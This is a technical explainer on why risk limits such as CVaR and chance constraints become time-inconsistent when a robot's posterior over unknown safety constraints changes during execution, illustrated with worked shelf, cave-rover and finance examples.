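# Time inconsistency of risk limits when an agent's beliefs about its constraints change during execution

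## Planning under a constraint that is still being learned

Time inconsistency occurs when an agent chooses the best plan it can find, carries out part of it, then solves the problem again from where it now stands and gets a different answer for the part that remains. The seminal work in economics is Strotz's 1955–56 study of how people plan their consumption over time (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019, *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*).

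The same mismatch can affect a limit on risk. Suppose a designer accepts a 5% chance that a robot will cause damage during a task, and the robot starts with a plan that meets this limit. Halfway through, it observes something new, and the chance of damage during the rest of the plan is now 12%, or 2%. The original 5% limit does not by itself determine what the robot should do next.

Such shifts are routine when the robot is still learning what its constraints are. Engineers often cannot list every constraint in advance, so they have the robot infer some of them from demonstrations (recordings of someone doing the task well). *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from a person's ranking of groups of demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*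 (2025) represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) and samples from it to find which further demonstrations would be most informative. Both methods give the robot a distribution over possible constraints.

### A shelf in an unknown place

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) tested a robot arm that had to work around a storage shelf without a map of it. They gave the arm two demonstrations, in which the demonstrator's detours were evidence of something to avoid. They modelled the forbidden region as a box defined by six numbers, its bounds along three axes. These numbers are the constraint parameter, θ, the fixed, unknown quantity that determines which behaviour breaks the constraint.

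θ can just as well be a limit on force. In another of their tests a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, carried a payload of unknown weight. One demonstration established that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe and left everything between there and 100 in doubt.

Demonstrations rarely determine θ uniquely. For example, a detour around the left end of a shelf gives considerable information about where that end is but is compatible with many positions of the right end. Chou and colleagues therefore keep every θ under which the demonstrations would have been locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved them, and spread probability over them. The result is the constraint posterior b_t, the robot's probability distribution over θ given everything seen up to step t, with b_0 the distribution at the start of the episode.

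New evidence z changes the posterior through Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) = p(z | θ) × b_old(θ) / Σ p(z | θ′) × b_old(θ′)

Here p(z | θ) is the probability of seeing z if θ were the true value, and the denominator sums over all candidates θ′ so that the new probabilities add up to one. Chou and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version, in which the probability of any θ that contradicts the evidence drops to zero and the remaining candidates share that probability in proportion to their own. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) use a graded version in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*. Their robot pushes an object into an occupied slot whose exact position it cannot see. The robot keeps a set of weighted candidate values of θ and multiplies each weight by how well that candidate predicted the latest measurement.

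Several kinds of evidence can arrive during the episode. A bump sensor registers a collision exactly. A laser range-finder detects obstacles within a bounded distance. A jump in joint torque shows that some part of the arm has touched something, but not which part. When the robot crosses a space unharmed, it can rule out every θ that would have made that space forbidden. Human corrections are also evidence. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a person's feedback as its evidence about what is unsafe.

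Bayes' rule only moves probability among the values of θ that the designer has allowed for. In the shelf test, the arm swung around the uncertain region and hit a box that nobody had modelled. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the contact and the free space, so the method switched to a two-box model with twelve parameters. Most of the theory of risk limits assumes that the true θ is among the candidates from the start.

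In a simplified version of the shelf example, the arm moves towards a front edge that is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 mm. The plan is to move 5 mm, so the probability of a collision is 5%. After 3 mm without contact, the edge must be in the remaining 97 mm, and the last 2 mm of the plan carry a risk of 2/97, about 2%. If a camera then rules out every position more than 20 mm from the start, the edge must be in the next 17 mm, and the same 2 mm carry a risk of 2/17, about 12%.

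### Why the posterior belongs in the state

A fixed constraint that the robot does not know is a simple kind of hidden state. The general model for hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only noisy signals about the state and acts on a probability distribution over the possibilities. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, studied the case in which the hidden variables stay constant or change in a fully predictable way. They proved that such a problem is equivalent to a collection of fully observable decision problems, one for each possible value of θ. The agent does not know which of these problems it is in, but it never moves from one to another. Their examples include an unknown mass and an unknown human preference. They do not treat safety constraints, but the result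 applies to them too, because it requires only a finite list of candidates and a θ that does not change.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-shot version of the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. After one growl from the left, opening the right door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should not open it yet. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97, and the expected value rises to about +6.7. The best action changes because the posterior does, even though the agent's physical situation stays the same.

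A planner therefore needs the pair (physical state, posterior). The pair is complete in a precise sense: once the agent has it, nothing further in the history helps to predict what it will see next. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the value V of a state s with posterior b satisfies

V(s, b) = max over actions a of { R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

where R is the reward averaged over b, γ discounts the future, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ is the posterior after the agent has seen s′. The best action thus takes into account what the agent stands to learn. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) use the same construction in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, with the full history standing in for the posterior, and they point out the price: the number of reachable states grows exponentially. A limit on the risk of the whole episode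 may require one more entry in the state, a record of the risk already taken.

Usage differs on whether θ counts as part of the state. Enwerem and colleagues call it a parameter and keep the word "state" for what the robot measures directly. The choice doesn't affect the mathematics, since one can always add θ to the state as a constant coordinate.

### Three ways to state the limit

Let C be the total loss from constraint violations over an episode. C is uncertain because θ is unknown and because motors and sensors are noisy. A designer can limit C in at least three ways.

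An expected-cost constraint puts a ceiling d on the average:

E(C) ≤ d

Constrained Markov decision processes usually limit expected cost, and *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows how to recover constraints of this type from an expert's behaviour. Such constraints don't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. For example, a 5% chance of losing 1 and a 0.05% chance of losing 100 both have an expected cost of 0.05.

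A chance constraint puts a ceiling on the probability of any violation at all:

Pr(violation) ≤ δ

The violation allowance δ is the highest probability of breaking the constraint over the whole episode that the designer will accept. To check a planned path, Chou and colleagues add up the posterior probability of every θ under which the path is safe and require a total of at least 1 − δ. Often no path meets an allowance of zero. In their quadrotor example, no path could reach the goal within 30 time steps while satisfying every constraint consistent with the demonstration.

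A chance constraint is also an expected-cost constraint, with a loss of 1 if anything goes wrong and 0 otherwise. De Lara and Leclère (2014), in *Time-Consistency*, write the probability of staying safe throughout as the expectation of a product with one factor per step. Each factor is 1 if the state at that step is allowed and 0 if it is not, so a single violation makes the whole product zero.

The third limit uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, and the constraint is CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave the form that most planners compute:

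CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E(max(C − η, 0)) / (1 − α) }

The auxiliary number η acts as a threshold. The formula takes the threshold and adds the average excess above it, scaled up by the size of the tail. Take α = 0.9 and a loss of 1 that occurs with probability 5%. At η = 0 the expression is 0 + 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. At η = 1 it is 1, in between it rises in a straight line, and below zero it is larger than 0.5. The minimum, and so the CVaR, is 0.5. A direct count agrees: the worst 10% of outcomes consist half of violations and half of harmless episodes, which average 0.5. (Rigter and colleagues and De Lara and Leclère use α for the share in the tail, so their level 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 in this formula.)

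CVaR is more informative than a chance constraint when violations vary in severity. Enwerem and colleagues apply it to the farthest the robot goes past the boundary, which is negative if the robot stays clear of it. They prove that if the CVaR of this quantity at level α is at most zero, the robot stays safe with probability at least α. The converse does not hold, because a chance constraint does not limit how severe the permitted violations can be.

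Any of these quantities is a static risk measure when it is evaluated once, from b_0 and the distribution of the whole episode's cost. Recomputing the same measure later from b_t gives the conditional risk. In the shelf example, the static probability of collision is 5% and the conditional probability is 2% or 12%.

### Two meanings of time consistency

Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, from 1957, is the natural standard for a plan carried out over time. It says that whatever the first decision and the resulting state, the remaining decisions of an optimal plan must be optimal for the problem that starts in that state. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call this formulation "quite vague" because it doesn't specify what "optimal" means at the later stage. An agent that minimises CVaR at the start could later minimise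 the CVaR of what remains, or something else, and the principle has no definite content until someone chooses that later objective.

If a robot only has to minimize expected cost, a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal after each observation. Suppose the robot could lower its expected cost after some observation by changing the rest of its plan. Including that change in the original plan would have lowered the expected cost averaged over all possible observations, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

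For other criteria, the consistency of the risk measure and the consistency of the plan are separate questions, and De Lara and Leclère point out that the literature uses one name for both. A risk measure is time-consistent if its later rankings never contradict its earlier ones. Suppose two courses of action cost the same up to Wednesday, and on Wednesday the first ranks as no riskier than the second whatever the agent has learned by then. The first must then rank as no riskier on Monday too. This property concerns only the risk measure and involves no decisions. A plan is time-consistent if the agent, solving the problem again later, finds that the rest of the plan is still optimal and still allowed.

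Shapiro and Pichler prove that, in problems that minimise the risk of a total cost, a time-consistent risk measure guarantees a time-consistent plan if there is only one optimal plan. If several plans tie, some of them may be time-inconsistent. Suppose a robot judges plans by their worst case, which is a time-consistent measure, and awaits one of two sensor readings. After the bad reading, every plan has a total cost of 10. After the good one, the robot can finish at a total cost of 3 or 8. Both plans have a worst-case cost of 10 at the start, so both are optimal, but the one that finishes at 8 stops being optimal once the good reading arrives.

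An agent can change its action without being inconsistent. If the plan was "reach 5 mm in, but withdraw if the camera shows the edge within 20 mm", a robot that withdraws is following it. De Lara and Leclère stress that the same sequence of problems can be consistent for one information structure and inconsistent for another. So when the constraint is being learned, the plan has to be a rule that maps the physical state and the posterior to an action, because a fixed list of movements will need revision for reasons unrelated to the risk measure.

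### What the agent can do after an update

When its posterior changes, the agent can keep following its original plan, including any contingencies, regardless of what the new posterior implies about the plan's risk. This is usually called precommitment. The agent can instead replan and apply the full original limit to what remains, effectively resetting the limit. Or it can replan using the original limit minus the risk already taken.

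The arm at the shelf can do any of these at the 3 mm mark. The designer's allowance was 5%. As assessed at the start, the first 3 mm used 3 percentage points of it, which leaves 2 on the simplest accounting. If reaching further is always better for the task, the arm goes to the following depths.

| Response | No contact so far | No contact, and the camera rules out edges beyond 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
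| Carry on with the original 5 mm plan | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| Replan with the full 5% | 7.85 mm | 3.85 mm |
| Replan with the remaining 2% | 4.94 mm | 3.34 mm |

Working systems differ in the same way. Enwerem and colleagues' controller re-solves its problem at every step with the whole CVaR limit. Rigter and colleagues' method tracks a running confidence level along with the state and the history. Once the robots are moving, Chou and colleagues' planner looks at each step for the safest available path, or for the one with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety, without holding the robots to a fixed risk allowance.

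## Why CVaR before an update disagrees with CVaR after it

At the shelf, the probability of a collision starts at 5% and becomes 2% or 12% as the arm learns more. A probability or an expected cost can change like this and still fit the first assessment. If z is the evidence that the agent will see and C is the total loss from violations, then

E(E(C | z)) = E(C)

The expected cost before an update equals the average of the possible expected costs after it. This is called the tower rule, and it also holds for the probability of a violation, which is an expected cost.

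CVaR does not satisfy the tower rule. Its values before and after an update can disagree even when the agent has no decisions left to make, so the disagreement comes from the measure itself.

### A reading that raises the risk or removes it

In the earlier example, a violation has a loss of 1 and a probability of 5%, so the CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.5. Suppose the robot takes a sensor reading partway through the plan. The reading has a 1/4 chance of raising the probability of a violation to 20% and a 3/4 chance of lowering it to zero. These probabilities satisfy the tower rule because 1/4 × 20% + 3/4 × 0 = 5%.

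After the bad reading, violations fill the worst 10% of outcomes, so the CVaR is 1. After the good reading, it is 0. The probability-weighted average of these values is 0.25, half the initial CVaR of 0.5. Taking the CVaR of the two later values instead gives 1, because the value 1 has a probability of 25%, which more than fills the worst 10%.

The two CVaRs disagree because the worst 10% of all outcomes is not the same set as the worst 10% within each posterior. Before the update, the worst 10% consists of 5 percentage points of violations and 5 of harmless episodes. The bad reading has a probability of 25%, so the worst 10% after it covers only 2.5 percentage points of the original probability, all of them violations. The worst 10% after the good reading covers the other 7.5 points, all harmless. Together these two tails also cover 10% of all outcomes, but they contain only half of the violations.

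Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, encountered this problem when they limited the CVaR of a system's distance from a safe region. They point out that if the designer calculates the CVaR in every limit from the information available at the start, the system may violate a limit when the CVaR is recalculated later with more information. Their controller therefore limits the conditional CVaR at each stage, given the information collected so far. In their model the safe region is known and the uncertainty comes from random disturbances, but the arithmetic is the same when the uncertainty is about θ.

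### Accepted after every reading, rejected before it

CVaR computed before an update can also give the opposite verdict to the one reached under every possible posterior. In this example, the loss is the depth of a violation in millimetres, negative when the robot stays clear of the boundary, and the limit requires CVaR at level 0.9 to be at most zero. A camera will soon show which of two equally likely cases holds. In the first, the robot ends up 10 mm past the boundary with probability 5% and 10 mm clear of it otherwise. In the second, the probabilities are the same but both distances are 1 mm.

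Once the camera has settled the matter, the CVaR is zero in both cases. In the first case the worst 10% is half +10 and half −10, and in the second it is half +1 and half −1. The plan therefore meets the limit whatever the camera shows. Before the reading, the worst 10% consists of 2.5 percentage points at +10, 2.5 at +1 and 5 at −1:

(0.025 × 10 + 0.025 × 1 − 0.05 × 1) / 0.1 = 2.25

The plan fails. In the first case alone, the tail includes episodes with 10 mm of clearance, which offset the deep violations. In the combined distribution, those episodes are among the best outcomes, so they drop out of the tail and episodes with 1 mm of clearance replace them.

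The reversal also occurs when losses can't go below zero, so it doesn't depend on negative losses, which let a wide clearance compensate for a violation. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and the loss is 10 with probability 1% in the first and 1 with probability 20% in the second. The CVaR is 1 in each case. Before the update, the worst 10% contains 0.5 percentage points at a loss of 10 and 9.5 at a loss of 1, so the CVaR is 1.45.

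The finance literature has known about this for a long time. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, compare a certain payoff of 1 with a gamble. They value both by the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which corresponds to level 0.99 here, except that higher numbers are better. One of two equally likely pieces of news arrives before the gamble pays out:

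- After the first, the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.6%, 2.5 with probability 2%, and 10 otherwise. The worst 1% averages 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.
- After the second, it pays 0 with probability 0.9% and 10 otherwise. The worst 1% averages 0.1 × 10 = 1.

After either piece of news, the gamble is worth the same as the certain payoff. Before the news, it pays 0 with probability 0.75% and 2.5 with probability 1%. The worst 1% of outcomes is therefore three-quarters 0 and one-quarter 2.5, which averages 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. A supervisor who requires a value of at least 1 would reject the gamble before the news and accept it afterwards, whichever news arrives.

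Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example of this kind in a control problem, based on *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999). The problem has a single policy and a CVaR limit of zero at level 1/3, so the measure averages the worst two-thirds of outcomes. The policy violates the limit at the first stage but satisfies it in both states that can follow. Chow and Pavone call such behaviour irrational because the decision-maker rules out a problem that will look feasible whichever state follows.

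The opposite reversal, where a plan meets the limit at the start but exceeds it after every possible reading, cannot happen. The conditional tails together make up 10% of all outcomes, and no 10% can be worse on average than the worst 10%. The CVaR at the start is therefore at least as high as the average of the later CVaRs. A plan that meets the limit at the start can still exceed it after some readings, as the plan in the first example does after the bad reading when the limit is 0.5.

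### CVaR as a cap on pessimism

There is another way to write CVaR that shows where the tower rule breaks. As Shapiro and Pichler set it out, CVaR is the highest average loss that one can obtain by reweighting the outcomes, subject to a cap:

CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of E(ζC), with E(ζ) = 1 and 0 ≤ ζ ≤ 1/(1 − α)

The weight ζ multiplies the probability of each outcome. At level 0.9, it can make an outcome at most 10 times as likely. The worst reweighting multiplies the probabilities of the worst 10% of outcomes by 10 and sets the rest to zero.

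In the first example, the weight on a violation is at its cap of 10, which raises the probability from 5% to 50% and gives the CVaR of 0.5. After an update, the cap applies again, this time to the conditional probabilities. Taking the CVaR of the later CVaRs gives 1 because it multiplies the probability of the bad reading by 4 and the conditional probability of a violation given that reading by 5, which makes both certain. Each factor is within the cap, but together they multiply the probability of a violation by 20, which exceeds the cap of 10 that applies before the update.

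Artzner and colleagues call this operation pasting. It uses one reweighted distribution up to the update and another after it, and the second may differ from node to node. In their example, two equally likely pieces of news are each followed by two equally likely outcomes, and reweighting can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 4/3. Two permitted distributions over the four outcomes are (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Suppose we keep the original even odds for the news, then use the first distribution after the first piece of news and the second distribution after the other. The four outcomes then have probabilities (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The two middle probabilities are double their original values, which exceeds the 4/3 limit.

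A set of distributions is stable if pasting its members never leads outside it. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) prove in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* that a risk measure defined by the worst average over a fixed set of distributions is time consistent exactly when that set is stable. The set for expectation is stable because it contains only the original distribution. The set for the worst case is also stable, because it allows any reweighting and so has no cap for pasting to break. The set for CVaR is not stable, because it caps reweighting at a finite value above 1 and pasting can exceed that cap.

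### The measures that obey the tower rule

Very few other measures pass, provided that risk depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss. Such a measure is law-invariant: two plans with the same distribution of losses have the same risk. CVaR, expectation and the worst case are all law-invariant. They are also coherent, which means that they satisfy four conditions:

- A loss that is at least as high in every outcome is at least as risky.
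- Adding a certain amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Mixing two losses is no riskier than the corresponding average of their risks (convexity).
- Multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.

Among law-invariant coherent measures, only expectation and the worst case satisfy the tower rule when one recomputes the same measure from the conditional distribution. Chow and Pavone credit this result to a 2012 paper by Shapiro and state it for coherent measures in general, but it requires law invariance. They construct other coherent measures that are time-consistent by applying one-step measures in sequence, and these are generally not law-invariant.

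Dropping the fourth condition admits one more family. Shapiro and Pichler report a theorem that Kupper and Schachermayer published in 2009: under some regularity conditions, a law-invariant measure that satisfies the first three conditions can obey the tower rule only if it is entropic. The entropic measure is

ρ_γ(C) = (1/γ) log E(e^{γC})

where γ > 0 sets the aversion to risk. It approaches the expectation as γ goes to zero and the worst case as γ goes to infinity. The tower rule follows in one line, because the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm:

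ρ_γ(ρ_γ(C | z)) = (1/γ) log E(e^{log E(e^{γC} | z)}) = (1/γ) log E(E(e^{γC} | z)) = ρ_γ(C)

This leaves an ordinary expectation, for which *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) likewise identifies time consistency with the tower property. The table below compares the measures on the first example, with γ = 3 for the entropic one. The last column applies the same measure again to the two later values.

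| Measure | At the start | After the bad reading | After the good reading | Later values combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Entropic, γ = 3 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022) reports a similar result for optimised certainty equivalents, which are computed by optimising over a threshold, as in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. In this class, only the expectation and the entropic measure are time-consistent.

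Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, state the conditions and weaken the theorem's original assumptions. Kupper and Schachermayer used infinitely many periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two are enough, and they do not assume convexity. Without convexity, γ can also be negative, which describes a risk-seeking agent. They still require the first two conditions, along with zero risk for a zero loss and positive risk for any loss that is never negative and has some chance of being positive. CVaR satisfies all of these conditions, so a small technical repair would not fix its failure.

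They also assume that fresh continuous randomness arrives after every date. A robot with a short list of candidate values for θ and a sensor with two possible readings does not meet that assumption. In such a small model, CVaR before an update may happen to agree with CVaR after it for a particular plan. Shapiro and Pichler give one case where the two always agree. If the evidence is independent of the loss, the conditional distribution of the loss never changes, so neither does its CVaR. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every loss and every kind of evidence.

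Each surviving measure has a drawback as a safety limit. Expected loss treats frequent small violations and rare large ones alike. The worst case depends only on which values of θ remain possible, however unlikely they are. If noisy measurements only lower the weight of a candidate value, as in the slot-pushing controller of Enwerem, Baras and Belta, the worst case may never improve.

The entropic measure depends on the scale of the loss. In the example, doubling the loss from a violation from 1 to 2 multiplies the entropic risk by about 4.6, from 0.22 to 1.02. A designer who changes the unit of loss must therefore change γ as well. *Deep Bellman Hedging* defends this for financial positions, on the grounds that risk should usually grow faster than position size. The same argument could apply to physical damage, but the designer would have to choose γ to suit the severity of the violations,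 and γ is harder to interpret than "the worst 10%".

### When the timing of information counts

Law invariance makes the initial risk independent of when the agent learns things. This is a strong implication when risk is assessed several times, although law invariance seems innocuous for a single assessment. Beiglböck and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent learns the first loss at an intermediate date and the second only at the end. Because the two losses have the same distribution, a law-invariant measure must assign them the same risk at the start.

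In 2002, Artzner and colleagues described this as a potential weakness of CVaR. They consider eight equally likely outcomes, two of which pay −5 while the other six pay 13, and average the worst three-eighths. The initial value is (−5 − 5 + 13)/3 = 1, however the two bad outcomes are arranged. If both bad outcomes follow the same intermediate news, the value falls to −5 after that news and rises to 13 after the alternative. If one bad outcome follows each possible piece of news, the value stays at 1 throughout. The first arrangement resembles a reading that reveals whether the constraint is dangerously close. In the second, the reading gives no information about the size of the risk.

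Beiglböck and colleagues propose a weaker requirement called adapted law invariance, under which two losses must have the same risk only if they have the same distribution and the agent learns about them in the same way over time. Under a mild continuity condition, they prove that the time-consistent measures with this property are exactly those computed backwards, by applying a law-invariant measure at each step to the risk computed for the next step. CVaR can be the one-step measure. Time consistency therefore restricts the choice to the entropic family only when combined with indifference to timing.

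The weaker requirement has a drawback. If one applies CVaR at each step in the first example, the risk is 1 when the robot takes the reading and 0.5 when it doesn't, even though the plan and the probability of damage are the same in both versions. A designer who cares only about what happens to people and equipment can reasonably object that an additional sensor should not double the risk of a plan that ignores it. On the other hand, Artzner and colleagues point out that intermediate information can matter even for a position that nobody can change, because supervisors may monitor it along the way. A robot whose operator checks its risk halfway through a task is in a similar situation. The appropriate requirement therefore depends on whether the limit concerns only the final damage or also the assessments made before then.

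### Recovering the first CVaR by changing the level

It is possible to keep the original CVaR and still express it through conditional CVaRs, as long as the level can differ from one posterior to the next. Shapiro and Pichler give the following decomposition, which Pflug and Pichler extended to general coherent measures in 2016:

CVaR_α(C) = max over w of E{ w(z) × CVaR_{α(z)}(C | z) }, with α(z) = 1 − (1 − α) w(z)

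The weights w(z) average to 1 and lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α). The weights that attain the maximum measure how common each reading z is among the worst outcomes, relative to how common it is overall. For example, w(z) = 2 means the reading occurs twice as often in the worst 10% of outcomes as it does overall.

The formula for the level follows from the cap on pessimism. Suppose the reweighting has already made a reading w times as likely. At level 0.9, the total factor for any outcome is at most 10, so a factor of at most 10/w remains for the outcomes after that reading. This is the cap for CVaR at level 1 − 0.1w. Keeping the level at 0.9 after every reading would allow another factor of up to 10, which is how the product of 20 arose earlier.

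In the first example, all of the violations follow the bad reading. They make up half of the worst 10%, and harmless episodes after the good reading can make up the other half. The bad reading then accounts for half of the tail, although its probability is only 1/4, so w = 2 and the level falls to 0.8. For the good reading, w = 2/3 and the level rises to about 0.933. The same procedure works for the example with the camera:

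| Posterior | Probability | w | Level | CVaR at that level | Probability × w × CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reading | 1/4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good reading | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.933 | 0 | 0 |
| Distances of 10 mm | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.95 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Distances of 1 mm | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0.85 | −1/3 | −0.25 |

The products add up to 0.5 in the first example and 2.25 in the second, which are the original values. The levels also average to 0.9 in each example because the weights average to 1.

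The levels need not be unique. In the first example, the harmless episodes in the tail all have a loss of zero, so some or all of them could come from after the bad reading. The level after the bad reading can therefore be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, with a matching level between 1 and 0.933 after the good reading. At 0.6, for instance, the conditional CVaR is 0.5 and the weight is 4, and the total is still 0.5.

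Shapiro and Pichler interpret their formula as describing a decision-maker who accepts more risk after encouraging news and becomes stricter after discouraging news. In the first example, the formula implies the reverse. After the bad reading, the level drops from 0.9 to 0.8, so the measure averages the worst 20% instead of the worst 10%, and after the good reading it becomes stricter. In general, the level falls in any posterior that contributes more than its share to the original tail. In the camera example, that is the posterior with distances of 1 mm, even though the deepest violations occur in the other posterior.

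The changing level also affects how to interpret Chow and Pavone's charge of irrationality. In the camera example, the plan passes after either reading only if the agent uses level 0.9 both times. At the levels that match the original assessment, the conditional CVaRs are 10 and −1/3, so the plan fails in the first case. The initial rejection and the later acceptance conflict because the agent applies different standards to the same outcomes. Changing the later standard can restore agreement, and several algorithms do this by including the current level in the state.

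Marzban, Delage and Li (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging*, show how much the level can matter once an agent has a choice. The seller of an option on a share trades the share twice to limit the possible loss, and initially minimises CVaR at level 0.6. If the share price is unchanged at the second trade, the original plan is to hold 0.7665 shares, but a seller who recomputes the best holding at level 0.6 would hold only 0.6154. The original holding is optimal at that point only for a level between 0.4580 and 0.4585. Switching to the recomputed holdings raises the CVaR, measured from the start, from 26.36 to 27.94.

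A designer can't work out the later levels from α and the posterior alone, because the levels also depend on which outcomes are in the chosen plan's worst 10%. Another plan could have different outcomes there, so two plans that lead to the same posterior may require different levels. Shapiro and Pichler describe the resulting consistency as retrospective because the decision-maker first solves the whole problem with the original CVaR, and only then derives the later criteria under which the solution remains optimal.

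## Limits that hold on average at the start and fail at a later belief

Expected cost obeys the tower rule, so it does not have CVaR's problem. A limit on expected cost can still make a plan inconsistent. If the agent will see evidence z and then carry on, a limit imposed at the start requires only that

Σ p(z) E(C | z) ≤ d

This limits the sum but none of its terms, so an optimal plan can exceed d after some evidence as long as it stays far enough below d after other evidence. The same is true of a chance constraint. In the earlier sensor example, the plan meets a 5% allowance even though the robot gets the bad reading a quarter of the time and then continues with a 20% chance of a violation.

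If costs are never negative and a plan meets its limit on average at the start, the probability that its expected cost later reaches k times the limit is at most 1/k. But a plan can meet a 5% limit on the probability of violation even if a violation is certain after one reading in twenty.

### A cave with two tunnels

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a rover that has to get through a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Rocks in tunnel A would do 10 units of damage to its wheels, and the limit on expected total damage is 5. Whether tunnel A is rocky is a constraint parameter with two possible values, although Ho and colleagues treat it as part of a general hidden state.

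The rover initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to rocks in tunnel A. If it drives up to the entrance, it gets a reading that is correct with probability 0.8. The probability of rocks then becomes 0.8 or 0.2, and the expected damage from entering becomes 8 or 2.

In the simplified version that they analyse, the rover first chooses between approaching A and committing to B, which has a reward of 10 and an expected damage of 5. If it approaches A, it takes the reading and chooses again. Entering A at that point brings a reward of 12 whatever the terrain. The plan to enter A after either reading has an expected damage of

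0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

so it meets the limit. Turning away after either reading would lower the reward, so this is the optimal plan. The limit does not even affect it: when Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, the best plan still had a reward of 12 and an expected damage of 5.

Now suppose the reading indicates rocks. The rover has not incurred any damage yet, so its limit is still 5. If it solves the problem again, it can't enter A, where the expected damage is 8, so it chooses B. Under the original plan, it would have entered A.

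When the agent replans after a reading, it solves the same problem from a different starting distribution. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the best achievable reward as a function of the starting distribution and the threshold. In the cave, changing the starting distribution from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the best action, even though the threshold stays at 5.

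Replanning also does worse than following either plan made at the start. The rover approaches A because it expects to enter, but if it is going to turn away after a bad reading, it would do better to take B immediately. In simulations of this example, replanning at every step earned an average reward of 6.12, compared with 10 for committing to B and 12 for the original plan.

Dynamic programming normally avoids such mismatches by working out the best action at each later point separately and combining the results. That doesn't work here because whether the rover may enter A after a bad reading depends on what it would do after a good one. The posterior after the bad reading is therefore not enough to determine whether A is allowed. For example, if entering after a good reading had an expected damage of 3 instead of 2, the average would be 5.5 and the plan would break the limit.

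Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In half of all runs, the agent deliberately exceeds the limit to get more reward, even though another action would keep it within the limit. They attribute this to the problem's formulation, since an algorithm that solves the problem perfectly will behave this way. The name is a little loaded, because the average damage over all runs is what the designer specified. An owner who has a large fleet of rovers and cares only about the total repair bill would have no reason to object.

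### Older examples with nothing hidden

The same thing happens when the agent can observe everything. Moshe Haviv gave an example in 1996, which *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces. A process starts in state x and moves with equal probability to state y or to chain 1, a group of states it never leaves. In y, the agent chooses between chain 2, which pays $10 per step, and chain 3, which pays $20. The constraint limits the average time spent in bad states to 12.5%. The process would spend 20% of its time in bad states in chain 1 and 10% in chain 3.

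An agent that plans from x can't choose chain 3, because the average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, but an agent that starts from y would choose it, since 10% is within the limit. In Haviv's example, the agent in y therefore gives up $10 per step to compensate for chain 1, which it can no longer enter. The reverse happens in the cave, where the low damage expected after a good reading lets the rover take a high risk after a bad one.

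Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal in y, but for a different limit. Let c(z′) be the expected cost of the plan after each outcome z′ that did not occur. After outcome z, the plan is optimal for the limit

d_z = (d − Σ p(z′) c(z′)) / p(z)

where the sum runs over all outcomes other than z. In state y this gives (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, which permits chain 2 but not chain 3. In the cave it gives 8 after the bad reading and 2 after the good one. The rover's original plan is thus consistent only if bad news relaxes its limit and good news tightens it.

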